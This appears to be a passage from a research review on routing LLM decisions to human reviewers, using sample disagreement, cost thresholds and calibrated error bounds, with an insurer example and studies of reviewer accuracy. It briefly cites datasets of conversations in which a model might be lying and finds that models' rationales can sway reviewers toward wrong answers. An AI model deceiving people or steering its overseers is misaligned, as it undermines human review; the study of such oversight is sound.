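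Nakamura and colleagues report more encouraging findings than Ni and colleagues, but the two studies tested different things. Nakamura and colleagues compared many models applying a rule, while Ni and colleagues mostly asked single models to predict people's disagreements about emotions, preferences and hate speech. Perhaps models share people's difficulty with unclear rules more than they reproduce the range of people's values. A study could test this by using the same models and texts for both tasks.

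A split can also count as either ambiguity or error depending on how a study treats human labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority matched the experts, which the paper reports as lower accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues would not assume that the models were wrong here, since another expert might have agreed with them. The insurer can check this by giving some split cases to two adjusters who work separately. If both reject the model's answer, it is probably wrong, and if they disagree with each other, the case may be contested.

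### A three-persona check for food assistance

*Beyond Average*, published by Propel, a US company that works on public benefits, gives an example of using disagreement between personas to check eligibility decisions. It is the company's own account of the project, not an independent evaluation. The example uses five invented case files from SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. One model reads each file as a legal aid attorney, an eligibility worker and a programme director, and if the readings differ widely, the case is flagged for human review.

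In one file, Maria applies for herself and her two children in North Carolina. She shares a flat with Jordan, her former partner, because neither can afford to leave before the lease ends. They share a fridge but say they shop and cook separately, and Jordan has covered part of the rent three or four times in the past year. Maria's income alone is below the limit, but the household's income is not if Jordan counts as a member.

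The attorney persona gives 80% to "not in the household". The eligibility worker gives 50% to "verify further", because quality reviewers treat shared food storage and help with rent as warning signs. The director gives 46% to "verify further", mainly out of concern for audits and consistent decisions. These percentages refer to different answers, although Propel presents them as the spread. Two of the three personas favour gathering more evidence, so part of the disagreement may come from missing context. Grocery receipts might help settle the question without anyone choosing between the attorney's priorities and the director's.

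When the prompts described the three personas only by job title, the model gave almost the same answer for each, and that answer matched the one it gave without a persona. The answers diverged only when the prompts described who reviews each person's decisions, which mistakes have the worst consequences for them and how much time they have. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* found little variation between personas based on real experts' writing and dissertations, but much more between models from different providers. Describing someone's incentives may change a model's decisions more than describing their knowledge, though the two projects used different tasks.

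The longer profiles also make disagreement easier to produce. Propel's attorney persona tries to use every ambiguity in the client's favour, and the eligibility worker has learned that wrongful grants are punished more harshly than wrongful denials. One of the project's tests checks that the personas remain distinct, which favours profiles that disagree. Another checks that each reading quotes the phrases in the file that support it, so a reviewer can at least see which facts the personas weighed differently.

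Propel consulted people with experience of benefits decisions, but does not report comparing the personas' judgments with those of real attorneys and caseworkers on the same files. All five files were contested by design, so the test does not show how often the personas would disagree on routine applications. Propel also acknowledges that the three personas run on the same model and therefore share its blind spots.

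## Choosing which cases go to a human

A disagreement score ranks cases by doubt, but the organisation has to choose how doubtful a case must be before a person reviews it. If the aim is to catch wrong answers, this threshold depends on how serious an error would be, how much a review costs, and how often reviewers make mistakes.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer to a case is wrong, *h* the reviewer's error rate, *C*ₑ the cost of an error and *C*ᵣ the cost of a review. Acting on the model's answer has an expected cost of *pC*ₑ. Escalating costs *C*ᵣ for the review, plus an expected *hC*ₑ for the reviewer's own mistakes. Escalation is therefore cheaper when

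$$p\,C_e > C_r + h\,C_e, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > h+\frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Suppose a review costs the insurer 5 euros, an error costs 100 euros, and reviewers are wrong on 5% of the claims they see. The threshold is 0.05 + 5/100, or 10%. Reviewing a claim costs 10 euros on average, including the cost of reviewers' errors. Accepting the model's answer costs an average of 14 euros if the chance of error is 14%, and 4 euros if it is 4%.

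If an error cost 1,000 euros, the threshold would fall to 5.5%. It cannot fall below 5%, because reviewers would also make mistakes at that rate. If reviewers are wrong on 15% of the flagged claims, the threshold rises to 20%, so the insurer needs to know their error rate on flagged claims specifically. It may also need separate thresholds for approvals and denials, since wrongly refusing a valid claim can cost more than wrongly paying an invalid one.

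*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right. The threshold is then the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, which is 5% for the insurer. Using that threshold with fallible reviewers would waste money. For example, a claim with a 7% chance of error would go to review at an average cost of 10 euros, when accepting it would cost an average of 7 euros.

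The rule does not apply to contested cases, because no single answer counts as correct. The insurer has to decide which of these cases are important enough for a person to settle.

### From agreement to the chance of error

The insurer can't read an agreement rate of 90% as a 10% chance of error until it has checked the rate on claims with known answers, since agreement is often poorly calibrated. Suppose an auditor finds the correct decision for 400 randomly chosen claims:

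| Samples that agree | Claims | Wrong | Error rate | Cost of accepting them (euros) | Cost of reviewing them (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 200 | 8 | 4% | 800 | 2,000 |
| 9 of 10 | 100 | 14 | 14% | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 8 of 10 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 1,200 | 600 |
| 7 or fewer | 40 | 16 | 40% | 1,600 | 400 |

In this audit, claims with nine matching samples have an error rate of 14%, above the 10% threshold, so the insurer should review them and accept only unanimous answers. The 14% estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true rate could still be 10%, as it would be if agreement were the chance of being right. Unanimous answers would then contain no errors, but the audit found eight, and these go unreviewed at any threshold.

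If an insurer skipped the audit and trusted a score that was overconfident by 5 points, it would in effect raise its threshold from 10% to 15%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that any such constant bias, whether toward overconfidence or underconfidence, raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more.

The size of the bias depends on the model. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied models that grade other models' answers, and examined the verdicts they had given a probability of at least 0.9. On the JudgeBench dataset, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 36 of 162 such verdicts (22%) and GPT-5.2 on 5 of 226 (2%). On RewardBench, the rates were 6% and 3%. These scores are probabilities from a single run, not agreement rates, but agreement rates also need to be compared with actual error rates.

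A simpler check is to sort labelled cases by their score, divide them into fifths, and see whether the error rate rises from each fifth to the next. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) did this with a risk score for panels of model judges, and the error rate rose steadily on three benchmarks. A steady rise is enough to order a review queue, but the cost rule also requires the error rate in each group.

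### A limit on errors among accepted cases

Some organisations have a fixed limit on errors instead of a cost estimate, for instance a promise that at most 10% of automatic decisions will be wrong. The error rate in an audit can fall below the limit by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a procedure that accounts for this possibility. Its models choose the better of two texts, such as two summaries, and a choice counts as wrong if most human annotators prefer the other text. If a model's confidence is too low, the case passes to a stronger model. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the case stays undecided, and an organisation could send it to a person.

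The procedure starts with a confidence score called Simulated Annotators. The researchers take five people's past choices and write one prompt for each person. Each prompt shows the model five of that person's choices and asks it to predict what the person would choose in the new case. With *E*ⱼ for the examples from person *j* and *N* for the number of people, the confidence is the highest average probability:

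$$c(x)=\max_y\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}P(y\mid x,E_j).$$

If the five prompts give the first summary probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.3, the model chooses that summary with a confidence of 0.72, the average of the five. The prompts form a panel that varies the examples given to the model rather than the role assigned to it.

Next comes a calibration set, which here contains 500 cases with known human answers. For any confidence threshold, the researchers count the *n* cases that reach it and the *k* cases among them on which the model is wrong. From these counts they calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the highest rate *R* at which *k* or fewer errors would still occur with a probability of at least δ:

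$$R^{+}=\max\left\{R:\ \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}R^{i}(1-R)^{n-i}\ \ge\ \delta\right\}.$$

Jung and colleagues set δ to 0.1. Suppose 60 cases reach the threshold and the model is wrong on 2 of them, an observed rate of 3.3%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing two errors or fewer would be

$$0.9^{60}+60(0.1)(0.9^{59})+1770(0.1^2)(0.9^{58})=0.002+0.012+0.039=0.053.$$

This is less than 0.1, so the procedure rules out a true rate of 10%. At a true rate of 8% the chance is 0.13, so the procedure can't rule it out. The chance equals 0.1 at 8.6%, which is the bound. With no errors, the formula reduces to 1 − δ^(1/*n*). An organisation would need 22 error-free cases to support a limit of 10%, 45 for a limit of 5%, and 230 for a limit of 1%.

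Finally, the researchers test the thresholds in order, starting with the strictest. They stop at the first one whose bound exceeds the limit and keep the one before it. With a limit of 10%, the insurer's audit gives:

| Samples that must agree | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 200 | 8 | 4.0% | 6.4% | Passes |
| At least 9 | 300 | 22 | 7.3% | 9.7% | Passes |
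| At least 8 | 360 | 34 | 9.4% | 11.7% | Fails |

Testing the thresholds in a fixed order protects against one passing by luck. If the insurer tried many thresholds and kept whichever looked best, each would be another chance for that to happen. With a fixed order, the insurer can end up with a threshold that breaks the limit only if the strictest such threshold passes the test first, and the chance of that is at most δ.

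The procedure accepts claims with nine matching samples, whereas the cost rule sends them to review. These claims have an error rate of 14%, but the unanimous claims bring the average for all accepted claims down to 7.3%. A limit on the average allows some groups to exceed it, and accepting this group costs the insurer 400 euros more than reviewing it. An insurer that knows its costs should therefore apply the cost rule to each group, and use the bound to check that it also keeps any promise about the overall error rate.

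### Results with 2024 models

Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on pairs of summaries, aiming for at least 90% agreement with people on the pairs the models decided. Mistral 7B, a small open model, judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4-turbo if GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low. The researchers repeated the experiment 1,000 times, each time randomly splitting the data into calibration and test cases.

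| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides every case | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, observed error rate below 10% in calibration | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, upper bound below 10% | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Thresholds chosen from the observed error rate missed the target about half the time. Thresholds chosen from the upper bound on that rate met it in 90.8% of runs with nearly the same coverage, though that version also used three models instead of one. An organisation normally calibrates once, so it would have about a 9% chance of getting a threshold that misses the target without knowing it. It would also need another way to settle the 44% of cases the method doesn't cover.

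People disagreed somewhat more about the cases that the models left undecided. The researchers had three to five people judge each chatbot answer in a sample. On average, 82% of the people agreed with the majority judgment in cases that the models left undecided, compared with 90% in cases that the models decided.

### Whether the annotators' views matter

Simulated Annotators seems to support the idea that different points of view reveal a model's doubt. The researchers tested this by replacing each person's labels with random ones and, separately, with the majority's labels. These are the results for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot instructions, and on the summaries. ECE is expected calibration error.

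| Source of the confidence score | AlpacaEval: AUROC | AlpacaEval: ECE | Summaries: AUROC | Summaries: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt without examples | 0.642 | 0.217 | 0.731 | 0.196 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.705 | 0.113 | 0.734 | 0.079 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.718 | 0.106 | 0.755 | 0.062 |
| Five prompts, individual people's labels | 0.723 | 0.095 | 0.755 | 0.039 |

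On AlpacaEval, random labels produced 0.063 of the total AUROC gain of 0.081. On the summaries, they produced only 0.003 of a total gain of 0.024, so real labels mattered more there. The majority's labels worked as well as individual people's labels for ranking the summaries, and were only 0.005 behind on AlpacaEval. Accurate examples therefore seem to help on some tasks, while the differences between people add almost nothing to the ranking.

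Individual labels improved calibration more than random labels did, but random labels still accounted for about 85% of the improvement on AlpacaEval and 75% on the summaries. Averaging over five different prompts may correct much of the overconfidence that a single prompt produces, whatever the prompts contain. Five neutral paraphrases might have done as well, but the experiment did not include them.

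Resampling did not do better than Simulated Annotators. For Mistral 7B, semantic entropy over 20 sampled chains of reasoning had an AUROC of 0.572 on AlpacaEval and 0.650 on the summaries, while Simulated Annotators had 0.632 and 0.654.

### Newer tests of the same idea

The models in those experiments are now old. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested Simulated Annotators on newer open models and compared using examples from five annotators with using examples from one chosen at random. The five-annotator version had the higher AUROC in seven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and the one-annotator version had the higher AUROC in the other five. The difference was never more than about 0.02, which again suggests that the mix of viewpoints contributes little.

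The guarantee did worse in their tests: Simulated Annotators should have met a target of 85% agreement in at least about 90% of runs, but its success rate ranged from 37.0% to 90.8% across eight settings. Jin and colleagues attribute this to confidence scores that do not rise steadily with human agreement. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the argument for testing thresholds in a fixed order holds for any score, so a poor score should reduce coverage without breaking the guarantee. On one dataset, a threshold on the model's own probabilities met the target in none of the 1,000 runs while accepting 59% of cases. If the test cases resembled the calibration cases and the procedure worked as described, chance variation in the test cases could not produce that result. An insurer would be wise to try its chosen threshold on another set of audited claims before relying on it.

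Jin and colleagues propose training a small neural network to estimate confidence from the model's probabilities under every combination of one to five examples from each annotator. With five annotators, this requires 155 prompts per case. The network had the highest AUROC in all twelve comparisons, between 0.64 and 0.79, but needed about 3,000 training examples for each dataset. Its success rate was higher than that of Simulated Annotators in every setting, but still ranged from 42.8% to 94.8%.

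*SCOPE* tests a method that shows the model the two responses in both orders, averages the probabilities, and uses the entropy of the average as the measure of doubt. The method's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.18 higher than that of Simulated Annotators in all six comparisons, although it needs two runs per case instead of five. *SCOPE*'s version of Simulated Annotators counts votes rather than averaging probabilities, which probably put it at a disadvantage. Still, varying the order of the responses appears to be more useful than varying the simulated annotator, at least when a model compares two texts.

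*SCOPE* also sets its threshold differently. It accepts a threshold if

$$\frac{k+1}{n}\le\alpha,$$

where α is the limit on the error rate, and it chooses the most permissive threshold that satisfies this. With 200 accepted cases and a limit of 10%, the rule allows 19 errors, while the upper bound used by Jung and colleagues allows only 14. *SCOPE* can be more lenient because its guarantee covers the average over many possible calibration sets, not each one. In its tests with a limit of 10%, the average error rate was 9.7–9.9%, so individual runs must often have gone over. An organisation that calibrates once and has a strict limit needs the stronger guarantee. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) aims for that stronger kind with models that judge whether an answer is correct.

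### When the model or the cases change

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases are representative of the cases the system will decide later. The weaker guarantee in *SCOPE* requires only that the order of the cases makes no difference, while the stronger ones require independent draws from the same distribution. All of them also assume that the system stays the same. A new model, a reworded prompt or a different temperature changes both the scores and the errors, so the guarantees no longer hold for the old threshold. The tenfold difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 in confident errors on JudgeBench shows how much changing the model can affect errors. An upgrade that reduces errors makes the old threshold stricter than necessary and wastes reviewers' time.

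After a model update, the insurer can reuse its audited claims, because the correct decisions don't depend on the model. It only has to run the new model on them and repeat the calculation. The insurer needs to know about the update to do this, so it should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one.

A change in the mix of cases is harder to deal with. Suppose 90% of accepted claims are routine, with an error rate of 4%, and 10% are unusual, with an error rate of 40%. The overall error rate is 7.6%. If a storm raises the share of unusual claims to 30%, the overall rate rises to 14.8%, although the model and threshold are the same. Even before the storm, the 10% limit did not protect customers with unusual claims.

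Jung and colleagues tested one such change by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The procedure still met its target in more than 90% of runs. At a target of 85%, coverage was 55%, compared with 63% in the main experiment. But the change was mild, since the questions came from the same platform and the same models judged the answers. The result is therefore little evidence of how the procedure would perform if an insurer added a new product or fraudsters learned what the model approves.

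Reviewers who see only escalated claims will not notice if errors rise among the accepted ones, so the insurer has to keep auditing a random sample of accepted claims. If it audited 100 a month, it would expect to find about 8 errors before the storm and 15 after.

### Learning when to escalate

An organisation can train a second model to predict when the first is wrong, instead of setting a threshold on one score. Bachar, Levi and colleagues did this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. Their system runs the language model once per decision and collects three kinds of signal: the probabilities of the possible answers, the model's stated confidence, and whether the output indicates that the case can't be decided because evidence is missing or the policy is unclear. A linear model then combines these signals into a score for how likely the answer is to be correct.

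Bachar and colleagues trained the system on about 3,500 labelled decisions about short texts and tested it on about 900 others. Its AUROC was higher than that of any single probability measure for all seven language models tested. For GPT-4o mini, it rose from 0.836 to 0.935. But on a set of videos in 12 languages, with about 800 training examples, the AUROC improved for only three of nine language models and fell slightly or moderately for the other six.

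They chose thresholds by cost, assuming that a review costs about 64% as much as an error. For GPT-4o mini, they report that the cost fell from $132 with the best single measure to $38. Their formula adds the cost of each error the system misses but also subtracts the cost of each error it catches, so these figures are not total costs. The number of errors each method caught can be calculated from the published F1 scores. The total below is the cost of missed errors plus the cost of reviews, assuming that reviewers are always right.

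| Method | Reviews | Errors caught, of 150 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | $127 |
| Best single measure | 331 | 117 | about $207 |
| Learned model | 148 | 105 | about $118 |

The learned model is better than the single measure because it caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. But it saves only about 7% compared with no review. If a review costs 64% as much as an error, reviewing pays for itself only when more than 64% of the flagged decisions are wrong, and here 71% were. A threshold tuned to the plain total cost might save more. For the insurer, whose reviews cost 5% as much as an error, far more reviews would be worthwhile.

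The learned score also needs calibration before the insurer can compare it with the 10% threshold. Bachar and colleagues removed many correct decisions from the training data so that the errors would not be heavily outnumbered. A model trained on such data will tend to overestimate the chance of error in ordinary cases.

The researchers tested the signals by removing one kind at a time. Removing the answer probabilities raised costs the most for most models, and removing the stated confidence raised them by roughly 5–15%. They left out repeated sampling because it is expensive, but an insurer that already draws ten samples could add the agreement rate as another signal. Bachar and colleagues also use the two reasons for not deciding. They send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use cases with unclear rules to prompt a revision of the policy.

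### Letting the model decide

An organisation could also ask the model whether to act or escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this on eight models, using recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. The model first made a prediction, using a hint about the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases. It then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. In the main experiment, the prompt did not mention any costs.

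The researchers estimated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalates half of its cases. A model with an 80% threshold mostly acts when its accuracy is higher and mostly escalates when it is lower.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
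| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

The insurer's rule of escalating cases with more than a 10% chance of error sets the threshold for acting at a 90% chance of being correct. GPT-5-nano's default threshold is close to this, but GPT-5-mini would usually act even with a 45% chance of being wrong. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. The estimates come from straight lines fitted to noisy and sometimes irregular data, so small differences between models mean little, but the range is far too wide to be noise alone.

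The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also poor. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate from its escalation rate. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

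On moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, all six models tested escalated at least 68% of cases, including Qwen3.5 9B, which otherwise tends to act rather than escalate. The hint made little difference. A model's own decision to escalate may therefore help identify contested cases, although some of these models escalate nearly everything.

Stating the costs helped some models. When the prompt said that an error costs four times as much as escalating, the correct threshold was 75%. The table shows how often two models then made the right choice between acting and escalating:

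| | Qwen3.5 9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5 9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of an error, and compare it with the cost of escalating. After training, the model made almost perfect decisions, even on a dataset it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was correct, but the accuracy figure was wrong, and only 48–68% of its decisions were right at the four-to-one cost ratio. Training had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own chance of error. The insurer can apply the rule itself in one line of code, but it has to audit claims to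 find the error rate.

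## What human review does with the flagged cases

The cost rule depends on how often reviewers are wrong on flagged claims, but an organisation may know only how often they are wrong on claims in general. The two rates can differ a lot, because a case that is hard for a model is often hard for a person too. If the doctor's letter is vague about whether asthma caused the infection, the model's answers will vary and the adjuster will have to guess.

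### Reviewers' accuracy on hard cases

Suppose the insurer's reviewers are right on 95% of all claims but only 75% of flagged ones. The insurer flags a claim when at most seven of the model's ten sampled answers agree. In its audit, these were 10% of claims, and the model was wrong on 40% of them. Out of 1,000 claims, reviewers therefore receive 100, including 40 that the model got wrong.

| | Expected from 95% accuracy | Actual, at 75% accuracy |
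|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 40 | 40 |
| Errors after review | 5 | 25 |
| Errors removed | 35 | 15 |

An insurer that plans with the overall figure expects more than twice the benefit it gets. Under the cost rule, the escalation threshold also rises from a 10% chance of error to 30%. If a better model were wrong on only 20 of the 100 flagged claims, the same reviewers would leave 25 errors, five more than if nobody had reviewed them.

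Shi, Christ and colleagues found a large drop of this kind in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026). They recruited 416 people online to judge 3,957 items, such as factual questions, agents' plans that might be unsafe, and conversations in which a model might be lying. Committees of three were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%. The published figures imply that the committees were right on 76% of the items that Sonnet got right, but only 37% of those it got wrong.

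Flagged cases include both kinds. Let *w* be the share of flagged answers that are wrong, *q*₀ the reviewers' accuracy where the model is wrong, and *q*₁ their accuracy where it is right. Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more answers than they spoil:

$$w\,q_0>(1-w)(1-q_1).$$

With the committees' accuracies, *w* has to exceed 39%. This assumes that flagged items are no harder for people than other items of the same kind. The raters were not specialists, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which people and models both make many mistakes, so an insurer's threshold will differ. The insurer can estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁ by having reviewers decide audited claims without seeing the correct answers.

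Some cases are also hard for people but fairly easy for models. *Beyond human gold standards* (Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models with human reviewers on 1,020 abstracts of clinical trials. One task was to extract the number of patients. When this required adding up treatment groups, individual reviewers' accuracy was 23 percentage points lower, while the models' accuracy was 3 to 6 points lower. If models disagree about such a sum, a calculator might settle it better than a person.

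Human review still has an advantage over asking another model. In Shi and colleagues' data, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) found a wider gap when people and four models tried to detect synthetic images presented as legal evidence. People's correctness correlated with each model's at 0.26 to 0.34, while the correlations between models were 0.66 to 0.84.

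### Combining people and models

Research on human–AI teams is mixed on whether adding a person helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

When people outperformed the AI on their own, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird images correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In an experiment with the same design on detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

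In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. At an insurer that escalates claims, by contrast, the model decides most of them alone. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, again found that teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). Dividing the work was associated with better results, though the analysis does not establish cause. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

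Medical imaging offers a more favourable example of dividing work between a model and clinicians. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues) presents CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an imaging model and when to defer to clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% on a large set of UK mammograms, in a setting the company calls hypothetical. The test used de-identified records, so it does not show how clinicians would perform if they received only the deferred scans. CoDoC also works with predictive imaging models, not with disagreement between a language model's answers.

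In *CoAnnotating*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2023) used disagreement between ChatGPT's answers to divide labeling between the model and people. They asked ChatGPT to label texts for six classification tasks, using seven differently worded prompts for each text. They kept ChatGPT's labels for the texts where its answers varied least and used human labels for the rest. They then trained a small classifier on the combined labels and measured its F1 score on new texts, averaged over the classes. The table shows the average of these results over the six tasks.

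| Labels used for training | Classifier's F1 |
|---|---|
| All human | 75.5 |
| 60% ChatGPT, selected by agreement across seven prompts | 70.0 |
| 60% ChatGPT, selected by agreement across runs of one prompt | 66.3 |
| 60% ChatGPT, selected at random | 65.0 |
| All ChatGPT | 62.3 |

Varying the prompt was more useful than repeating it. ChatGPT usually gave the same answer each time it received the same prompt, so most texts had an entropy of zero and repeated runs could hardly rank them. Part of the difference comes from better labels, because the majority answer across seven prompts was slightly more accurate than the majority answer across repeated runs. Li and colleagues treated the human labels as correct by definition. Their experiment shows that disagreement can identify texts where human labels are worth paying for, provided those labels are correct.

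### Few direct tests

Few studies send cases to people when language models' answers disagree and then measure how accurate the people are. Courvoisier and colleagues came close in a study that accepted an answer on whether a trial tested a drug only if at least four of five models agreed. The models decided a median of 86.6% of abstracts this way, with 97.8% accuracy. They suggest giving the rest to people but did not measure how accurate people would be on those abstracts. When at least four models contradicted the human answer, the two original reviewers had usually disagreed with each other. Reviewers would probably also disagree on some of the abstracts left for people.

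Shi and colleagues tested several ways of choosing between a person's answer and a model's. Their measures of the model's doubt included the agreement rate and entropy of five sampled answers. Across 260 combinations of dataset, measure, calibration and type of human help, the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better of the person and the model. This is a demanding comparison, since an organisation may not know in advance which of the two is better. But the researchers picked the best rule after seeing the test results, which should have made the method look better than it is.

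Choosing perfectly between Sonnet's answers and those of unassisted people would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, so the problem was finding the cases where people were right and the model was wrong. Selection by agreement missed many of these cases in the deception tasks. When the model gives the same answer in every sample, its agreement provides no reason to prefer the person's answer. People had also answered every item before the selection, so the experiment did not test how they behave when they know a case has been flagged.

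Human review does not always help most where disagreement is largest. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) predicted the scores of conference papers from AI assessments plus human assessments of a few selected aspects. When people assessed the two aspects with the largest predicted gap between AI and human judgment, the average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than when the two aspects were chosen by a rule designed to reduce error.

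### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer can see the claim alone or with the model's conflicting answers. Seeing the answers may save time and help the reviewer find the disputed facts, but it may also lead the reviewer to follow the model. Shi and colleagues tested something similar by showing some raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's confidence.

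The committees' overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5% without the candidates to 61.7% with them. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items where Sonnet's separate benchmark answer was wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on items where that answer was right. The table applies these results to flagged cases, on the assumption that the committees' accuracy depends only on whether the model was right.

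| Flagged answers that are wrong | Model's accuracy | People who see only the case | People who also see the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 68% | 71% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 58% |
| 60% | 40% | 53% | 46% |

Showing reviewers the model's candidate answers helps where the model is usually right, but in those cases the organisation would do better to accept the model's answer. It hurts where the model is often wrong, which is where human review could help most. On a lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. They did not know which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so its rationales may have persuaded them.

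Shi and colleagues collected data for the two conditions in separate studies and did not establish that raters were randomly assigned, so differences between the raters could explain part of the result. They also asked one model for alternative candidates rather than using samples that happened to disagree.

In another condition, agreement between samples did determine which parts of a task people had to answer themselves. Gemini divided each task into smaller questions and answered each several times. Raters saw a suggested answer where Gemini's answers mostly agreed, and had to answer the remaining questions unaided. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini supplied answers to 96% of the questions, so raters mostly checked its work. Across all datasets, committees' accuracy on items that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

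Withholding doubtful predictions can reduce this deference. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives* (2025) tested this with clinicians who assessed patients for pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The model averaged 10% accuracy on 28 of its 135 predictions, and the study compared showing these 28 with hiding them. The clinicians always saw the other 107, on which the model averaged 91%. Hiding the bad predictions helped overall but led to more missed diagnoses. The researchers used the correct answers to choose which predictions to hide. A real system wouldn't have those answers, so it would also hide some good predictions.

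Showing reviewers the evidence without the model's verdict may be a better compromise. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which raters relied on a model more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its conclusion. The insurer could highlight the exclusion clause and the doctor's sentence about asthma, let the reviewer decide, and only then reveal the model's answers. On a contested claim, the conflicting reasons may be what the reviewer needs to weigh. Wawer and Chudziak's hate-speech study could not test this because it had no moderators.

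### False flags and unflagged cases

Reviewers may pay less attention if most flags turn out to be false. Research on visual search has found that people miss more targets when targets make up no more than about 10% of what they inspect. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this from airport security and breast cancer screening. In the colorectal cancer study, only 9% of the flagged clinical notes contained a symptom that the model had missed, which would fall just inside that range. Reading notes differs from searching images, but the risk seems similar.

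Pesenti and colleagues found a different effect when they had 226 people each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Those who saw mostly one class were less accurate on that class than those who saw a more even mix. The researchers suspect that participants expected a balance and began to doubt their judgment after a long run of the same answer.

Flagging can create runs of similar cases. On chest X-rays, three methods that each referred 10% of all cases to people referred 38–48% of cases in the rarer class. If an insurer's model is unsure mainly about claims that deserve denial, a reviewer who has just denied nine in a row may hesitate over the tenth. Pesenti and colleagues limited the number of images to avoid fatigue, so their result does not show what happens after a full day of false flags.

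Flags may also lead reviewers to pay less attention to the unflagged cases. An adjuster who still signs every decision letter may assume that an unflagged claim needs no checking. Shi and colleagues cite older research on automation, in which people monitored a system less carefully when their workload was heavy and when they trusted it most. Their experiment did not test this effect, because the raters did not know which items a system would have flagged.

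### Auditing unanimous answers

To find the errors the model repeats in every sample, the insurer has to audit unanimous claims at random. Auditing claims that reviewers pick because they look suspicious could find errors, but it would not show how common those errors are.

Suppose 2% of unanimous decisions are wrong. The chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance, the insurer needs

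$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}=148.3,$$

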